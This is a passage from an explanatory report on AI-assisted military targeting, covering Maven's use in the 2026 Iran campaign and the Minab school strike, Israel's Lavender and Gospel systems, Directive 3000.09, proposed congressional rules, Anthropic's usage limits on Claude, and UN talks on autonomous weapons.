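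The number of Maven users is a poor guide to the number of people checking targets, because many users may only look at the map. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts, about 2,500 of them belonging to regular users. By May 2025, Whitworth counted 20,000 active users across the armed forces. CSIS estimates that there are now roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

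### The 2026 operations against Iran

The American campaign began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools were sifting large amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. Stanley said Maven also picked the unit best placed to strike each target and drew up courses of action, including the route and munitions. After an attack, it could review the damage and produce a new target list within minutes.

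The White House said all 13,000 targets were legitimate military targets. They included more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. But news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings, and critics blamed overreliance on AI for some deaths.

The totals do not show how many targets the software found. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades and Central Command maintains. Maven may therefore have mainly helped schedule and assign attacks on sites that people had chosen long before. That would still make the campaign faster, and the age of the list would matter more.

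### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. A local prosecutor put the total at 156, after Iranian state media had given higher figures.

The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for the strike and had used outdated targeting data. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed with two sources that the early findings pointed to an American strike, and reported that an error in the target list was probably the cause.

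The Pentagon has been slow to say so itself. Cooper testified only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes. In July, Associated Press (2026) quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Egypt Independent reported that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. An official told KEYT that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

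In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, so the public account still rests largely on leaks.

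Albergotti's sources explained how such a mistake could pass several reviews. Military lawyers examine the target list, and other reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. At Minab, the newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and even Iranian business listings mentioned the school. But a reviewer who saw only a recent image and a database entry for a military base had little reason to request a comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

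The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also describes flaws in the Defense Intelligence Agency's target database and delays in moving to its replacement.

It is not publicly known whether AI contributed to the strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error probably caused the strike. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but describes a preliminary Central Command assessment in which the school was on an "AI-generated target list" that had not received enough human supervision.

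These accounts may partly concern different questions. The officials' explanation makes it less likely that an algorithm mistook a school for a base, but it does not rule out that software contributed in other ways. Software could, for example, have copied the old database entry into a new list where it looked current. It could also have let planners prepare so many strikes that reviewers had less time for each.

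More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in March to ask about the use of AI in the strikes. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning was about human approval in general and was not a finding about Minab.

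The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on every strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. This allegation does not depend on whether AI was used.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Reports from Gaza are more specific about how little time a reviewer might spend. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender identifies people by their apparent links to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 people, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. An Israeli intelligence source told The Guardian that they spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

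The magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call broke the story in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They reported that the army had manually checked a sample of Lavender's selections, found about 10% of them wrong and approved the system for wide use. They also reported that officers often spent their 20 seconds mainly confirming that the target was a man.

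The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to The Guardian. It had described the Gospel on its own website in 2023.

| What was reported | What the Israeli military said |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
| About 10% of its selections were wrong | The military does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one; the statement gave no error rate |
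| Officers reviewed each target for about 20 seconds | Analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful; the statement gave no average time |
| The Gospel worked so fast that officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory" | The Gospel gives an analyst a recommendation, with the goal that machine and analyst agree completely |

The sources were anonymous, and no outsider has audited the system. But the two accounts could both be accurate, since the military's reply about review described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Complete agreement between analyst and machine is an ambiguous goal because it could mean that the software is always right or that the analyst has stopped checking.

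If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review the list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Confirming that a target is a man would remove women the software had selected by mistake, but not a civilian man using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, which was one of the errors the officers described.

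### Whether approval is control

Many reviewers can work in parallel, so a high rate of strikes does not by itself prove that they had too little time. The average review time depends on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon has not published for Iran. The first three rows below use assumed staff numbers.

| Case | Reviewers' total time | Average per target |
|---|---|---|
| Army goal of 1,000 decisions in an hour, 20 reviewers | 20 hours | 72 seconds |
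| 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each | 240 hours | 14 minutes |
| The same, with 200 reviewers | 2,400 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Lavender, as the intelligence source described it | Not reported | 20 seconds |

A reviewer could compare two satellite images and search a public map in fourteen minutes, but probably not in seventy-two seconds. Reviewers had also examined many of the Iranian targets before the war, so people spent more time on them in total than the first day's pace suggests. However, an earlier review is useful only while its facts remain true, and a building can become a school after a lawyer has approved striking it as a base.

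More time would not have helped a reviewer of the Minab target who checked only the same database. Legal review has the same weakness, because a lawyer who reads that a site is a naval base can correctly reason that attacking it is lawful, even if the record is wrong. As on the Vincennes, extra approvals add little if they all rely on the same unchecked information. Reviewers therefore need access to the underlying images and their dates, and to sources that were not used for the original entry.

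Reviewers' freedom to refuse is harder to assess. American reviewers can formally flag or reject a target, unlike a crew that can only watch. But junior staff in a headquarters may hesitate to slow a campaign whose commanders praise its speed. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that standard tests of AI models reveal little about how people in a hierarchy use the models under pressure. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine. The experiments on automation bias make this plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of it from a working targeting cell.

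Neither the American nor the Israeli military has published how often reviewers reject target nominations, which would be the most direct evidence about human review. It can even be impossible to trace afterwards whether AI played a part. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

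A rejection rate would at least show the most errors reviewers could have caught. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers reject ten. Even if all ten rejections are correct, 90 mistakes remain among the 990 approved targets, or 9.1%. A higher rejection rate would not prove that the checking was good, since reviewers might be rejecting correct nominations. To test that, a separate team would need to re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected nominations.

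### Whether the tools can reduce harm

The strongest argument for AI in targeting is that people miss important facts in the data they already collect. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Retired General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that AI should help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula distinguished between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it.

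The Minab strike supports part of this case. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented it, and software can do both for every site on a list. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want targets automatically compared with services such as Google Maps, so that a person can examine any mismatch.

Such a check could be practical even if it produced many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 listed sites have become civilian, and that software flags 90% of those and 3% of the rest. It would correctly flag 18 sites, wrongly flag about 299, and miss two civilian sites, which would remain on the list. If each flag takes half an hour to examine, 20 analysts could finish in a day. Planners preparing a list of fixed targets usually have that much time, though a missile crew does not.

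Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of such changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff use more public information and update planned targets before a strike. But Maven cannot correct the official databases, so an old error could return unless someone fixes the original entry. No published figures show how many mistakes the new checks have caught.

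Saving time also protects civilians only if a force uses that time for checking, and the Pentagon had been cutting the staff who did much of that work. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a programme begun in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The administration ended the programme in 2025, though current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced harm. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

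There is little evidence from past wars on whether AI reduces civilian harm. In an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after US forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. This weakens confident claims that AI makes strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and the number of strikes involving Maven remains classified.

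## Rules on who may authorise the use of force

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot, although American and Israeli officials defend their targeting software by saying that people make the decisions. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows weapons that choose their own targets, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use.

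### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Category | Definition | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected | Human in the loop |
| Autonomous | Once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator | Human on the loop or out of it |
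| Operator-supervised autonomous, a type of autonomous weapon | Can select and attack targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Human on the loop |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

The operator can also select a group, but it has to be a particular one, such as a certain flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a model of tank or aircraft. An officer who orders a drone to destroy four tanks parked beside a bridge has selected the targets, but if the order is to destroy any tank of a certain model in the valley, the drone selects them.

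These definitions depend on who makes the choice, not how carefully they make it. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target proposed by software, as the intelligence source described for Lavender, would still seem to have selected it. The directive also exempts systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover targeting software such as Maven.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify this, and the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, also noted the omission.

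The vagueness lets the Pentagon treat a missile interceptor differently from a drone that hunts vehicles. It also makes the rule hard to break, because officials can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate. Judgment over the use of force includes more than approving a shot. A commander exercises some judgment by deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what.

Suppose a commander allows an uncrewed aircraft to attack anything its software identifies as an enemy fighter inside a certain area. With invented numbers, six harmless aircraft enter the area each hour and the software mistakes 1% of them for enemies. The expected number of mistaken attacks is:

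harmless aircraft per hour × hours × error rate

A ten-minute permission gives 6 × 1/6 × 0.01 = 0.01, or one mistaken attack in every 100 such missions. A two-hour permission gives 0.12, or 12 in every 100. The commander can therefore cut the expected number of mistaken attacks twelvefold by shortening the permission from two hours to ten minutes, without reviewing individual targets. But the commander has to estimate the air traffic and the error rate beforehand, and the time limit stays the same if an airliner is diverted into the area five minutes later.

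The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing.

The controls must also make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A Patriot display that met the first requirement might have warned the tactical director in 2003 that readying a launcher would fire it. The armed forces must also test weapons against enemies who adapt, and certify that operators have been trained to use judgment. These duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons too, and they could improve safety more than the disputed word "appropriate" does.

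The directive calls for a risk of mistaken attack that is acceptable and still allows the mission to succeed, rather than the lowest possible risk. According to the directive, a weapon could reach the lowest risk by never firing.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before the armed forces can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must confirm, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

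An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The rule is meant to stop a weapon approved for one job from gradually being used for another without review. It is harder to apply to machine-learning software, because developers may update it every few weeks and a small change in code can have a large effect on behaviour.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

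- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft, or bases with people in them, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only attacks on *materiel*, or military equipment. The directive takes this term from the Pentagon's general dictionary and adds nothing about equipment with people inside. An incoming missile is clearly materiel. A crewed fighter is also equipment, but destroying it will probably kill the pilot.

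The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

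Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to help officials through the review, but placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### Three weapons under the directive

The rules are easier to judge when applied to particular weapons.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A drone fires a missile at an aircraft that a pilot in another cockpit has approved | Semi-autonomous | No |
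| A missile defence battery in automatic mode protects a base from incoming missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| An uncrewed aircraft searches an area and attacks the vehicles it identifies as hostile | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The first drone stays in its category only if the pilot approves a particular aircraft or formation as a target. If the pilot instead set parameters that covered every unidentified aircraft in an area, as the Air Force's wording for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft might allow, the directive would classify the drone as an autonomous weapon and require the senior review.

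The missile battery shows most clearly that the directive does not require a human in the loop, because it fires unless someone stops it and is exempt from the review. Designers must give the operator a way to stop an attack, but the definition sets no minimum time for the operator to act. Patriot crews in 2003 had this ability and still shot down two friendly aircraft. The exemption is easier to justify during a mass missile attack than when a crew leaves the same mode on all day while friendly aircraft fly overhead.

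The third weapon needs the review because it attacks instead of defending, even if an operator watches it over a data link and can call it back. The same aircraft might also carry a small interceptor that automatically destroys missiles aimed at the aircraft. That interceptor could fall under the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, as long as an operator could supervise it. An official therefore has to classify each use of a weapon separately, and an aircraft with an autonomous mode isn't exempt from review just because its crew expects to use the other mode.

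### The 2026 argument over definitions

The Pentagon's push to put AI into more weapons has reopened the question of which weapons count as autonomous. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) observed that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning and argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

There is a good case for the cautious approach. The distinction between targets selected by an operator and targets selected by the weapon is simple enough to use, and it already covers weapons from homing missiles to drones. A new definition based on a technology such as machine learning would miss older weapons such as Aegis, which can fire by itself using if-then rules. It could also include a learned program that only steadies a camera.

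However, the distinction works poorly when software assembles the choice and a person only confirms it. An update could count an operator's approval as selection only if the operator had enough time and information to reject the target. Compliance would be harder to check than under the present wording, because investigators would need to know what the operator saw and for how long. The change would also bring many existing approval systems under closer review, which officials who want to field AI quickly are likely to resist.

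### What Congress proposed

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but it would need Congress to change a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but attached more definite requirements to it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

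| Requirement in the Senate committee's text | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the system and receive adequate data about it | Makes it harder to count a person as supervising when they cannot see what the weapon is doing |
| The system includes a means of intervening or ending its operation | Gives legal force to a veto, though a veto still needs time and a working link |
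| A fail-safe allows manual control | Helps a crew whose software has failed, but less so an uncrewed aircraft that has lost contact |
| The system keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection | Lets investigators trace a mistaken attack |
| The Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Provides evidence about errors that killed nobody |
| No use of AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch or detonation | Reserves that decision for people |

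The records and the repository would fill serious gaps. The Pentagon could not determine whether AI had been used in strikes in Iraq in 2024, so nobody could learn from any part the software played. Because near misses are more common than disasters, reports of them would reveal a fault sooner. But a crew may be reluctant to report that it almost shot down a friendly aircraft if the report could end someone's career.

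The committee also wanted to write the senior review into law and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work under realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A cut that large could leave the office with too few testers to check the weapons thoroughly.

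The framework largely followed a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put strong limits in the final bill as well. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, discussed the bill in the context of a year of open disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon.

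On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a version negotiated with the House of Representatives. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, standards for autonomous defences against small drones and changes to weapons testing. The Senate committee's framework does not appear in the section headings of the procurement and research titles, but negotiators may have kept it in later titles, where rules for the whole department often go. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA* promotes the bill as speeding up autonomous systems and lists no limits on them, but a short publicity sheet is weak evidence of what a very long bill leaves out. The June framework should therefore count as a proposal, not law.

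### The nuclear exception

The Senate committee's text would rule out machines completely for only one decision, a nuclear launch. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Speed matters here too, since a president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. But a launch based on a false alarm could kill millions of people, and submarines that are likely to survive a first strike make an immediate response less necessary.

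The ban would apply to the decision to launch or detonate. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the ban also does not mention the analysis of warning data. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles, the president would still decide whether to launch, but the false report would be the main reason to do so. A complete rule would also require a second warning source with separate sensors and software.

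### Anthropic's limits on its own models

Companies can also restrict what the military does with their products. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either use, but that the law should set the limits and no company should dictate how the military operates.

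Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work, and moved to replace Claude. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither court decided whether a supplier may impose such limits.

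Anthropic's condition was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits fully autonomous weapons after review. The Pentagon's objection was reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Wei and Shu had warned of this kind of dependence on suppliers. But a company that declines to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe is not vetoing a military operation if the military can buy from someone else. The company may also know more than the military about how the model fails.

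The limit would have been difficult to enforce in any case. Claude helped intelligence officers find points of interest, and Anthropic would have needed detailed knowledge of classified systems to tell when that help had become part of an autonomous weapon. A limit set by one supplier also binds only that supplier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argued in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) that governments must set the rules.

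### Other governments and the UN talks

Britain's policy on military AI, published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. Like the American directive, the policy does not require a person to approve every shot.

The same year, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five features of such weapons, including that no human is involved at any stage and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would cover very little, because almost any designer could avoid it by adding an off switch.

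Governments have discussed common rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what autonomous weapons are, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and calls for human judgment and control. It also covers ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

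States disagreed about what they had accepted. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form, and saw no need for new restrictions. A shared commitment to human control may change nobody's behaviour if each government decides what control means. The legal blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) therefore asks whether the report amounts to "consensus without agreement". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is more hopeful, describing the text as incomplete but good enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

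JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from states including the United States and Russia prevented the treaty's 128 members from starting treaty negotiations at their review conference in Geneva on 21 November. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

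The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are fair. The experts will now draft a text rather than only discuss the subject, but the states that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could be stronger, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out, which would probably include those with the most advanced weapons.

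### Why require a person to approve

The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. People who want that control to include approval of each attack mainly make arguments about responsibility, dignity and error.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a just war requires that someone can answer for each wrongful death. If an autonomous weapon attacks surrendering soldiers, its programmer may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, its commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

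One reply is that a commander answers for the decision to use the weapon. Armies already hold people responsible for where they lay mines, although nobody approves each explosion. The directive similarly requires appropriate care from everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon. This reply is more convincing for dangers a commander could have foreseen, such as using a drone in a city when it is prone to confuse buses with troop carriers, than for a failure that neither testing nor experience had revealed. It is also hard to assign responsibility when a conventional missile malfunctions in an unforeseen way, but a weapon that selects targets can fail in many more ways.

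The argument from dignity is that nobody should be killed because a program matched them to a pattern, without any person having considered whether they should live. This objection would apply even if the program never made a mistake. Sceptics reply that a bomb aimed at a building also kills people its crew never thought about, and that an official's 20-second glance gives a victim little dignity. The argument is strongest against weapons that target individual people and hardly applies to an interceptor that destroys a missile, so it supports a ban on anti-personnel systems more than a rule covering every use of force.

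The practical argument for requiring human approval is that a person may notice a mistake and can limit how far it spreads. If 50 drones share software that mistakes ambulances for missile trucks, all 50 might attack ambulances within minutes. An operator who approves one such attack can refuse the next if they learn the result in time, but the other operators also need to hear about it.

### Why let the weapon decide

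The usual argument against requiring human approval for every use of force is that approval takes too long. This is persuasive for missile defence, but it justifies an exception only for attacks that leave no time for approval. A planner who has known about an ammunition depot for a month has had time to check it.

Jamming is a harder problem for an approval rule because it can cut a drone off from its operator. A government that accepts the rule while its enemies do not may lose battles, and its own soldiers and civilians would suffer as a result. Supporters can answer that the rule still allows a drone to attack a fixed target that a person approved before take-off. This answer does not cover moving targets, for which militaries most want autonomy.

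Some people also expect machines to make fewer mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel no anger or fear and need not shoot first to protect themselves. Russia told the UN talks that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war aim to prevent. If so, a rule requiring human approval could cause more wrongful deaths than it prevents, which would make it hard to defend on grounds of safety.

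Arkin makes a good point about self-protection, but it mostly supports removing the crew. An uncrewed aircraft can wait while a distant operator checks a doubtful target, because it has no crew to lose if the target turns out to be hostile. To justify letting the aircraft choose targets as well, supporters of this would need to compare it with operators who had adequate time and information, in tests with civilians and friendly forces present, and count the wrongful attacks made by each. Neither the directive nor the Senate committee's framework requires that comparison.

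### Blame without control

An approval rule may also cause an operator to be blamed for a decision that the machine effectively made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003 is arguably an example.

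This objection uses the argument from responsibility against the rule. Requiring a person to sign off on every attack ensures that investigators can identify who approved it, but not that this person could have prevented the mistake. The rule may even make matters worse if manufacturers and senior officers take fewer precautions because someone below them will answer for the result.

One response is to make approval a real decision by giving operators enough time, independent information and the freedom to refuse. Wei and Shu's conditions have the same purpose. This is the best solution where it is possible, but rules cannot give operators more time during a missile attack. Treating a crew with five seconds to decide as if it were making a considered choice would only make it a crumple zone again, blamed for a decision it barely controlled.

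Another response is to assign responsibility to the people who had control. If operators could not have detected a false label, investigators should look at the engineers who wrote the criteria, the commanders who chose the mode and the officials who approved the weapon. The senior review helps because it identifies three officials who accepted the risk. Governments can also compensate victims without proving that any individual was at fault. Critics fear that spreading responsibility so widely would let everyone escape it, and an operator who expects no blame has less reason to check the labels.

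Investigators can avoid both results only if they know what each person could see and do. An officer who ignored a civilian transponder code on the screen deserves more blame than one whose screen never displayed it. The target-selection records in the Senate committee's text could help distinguish the two cases, provided they cover the operator's display and the time the operator had as well as the software's reasoning.
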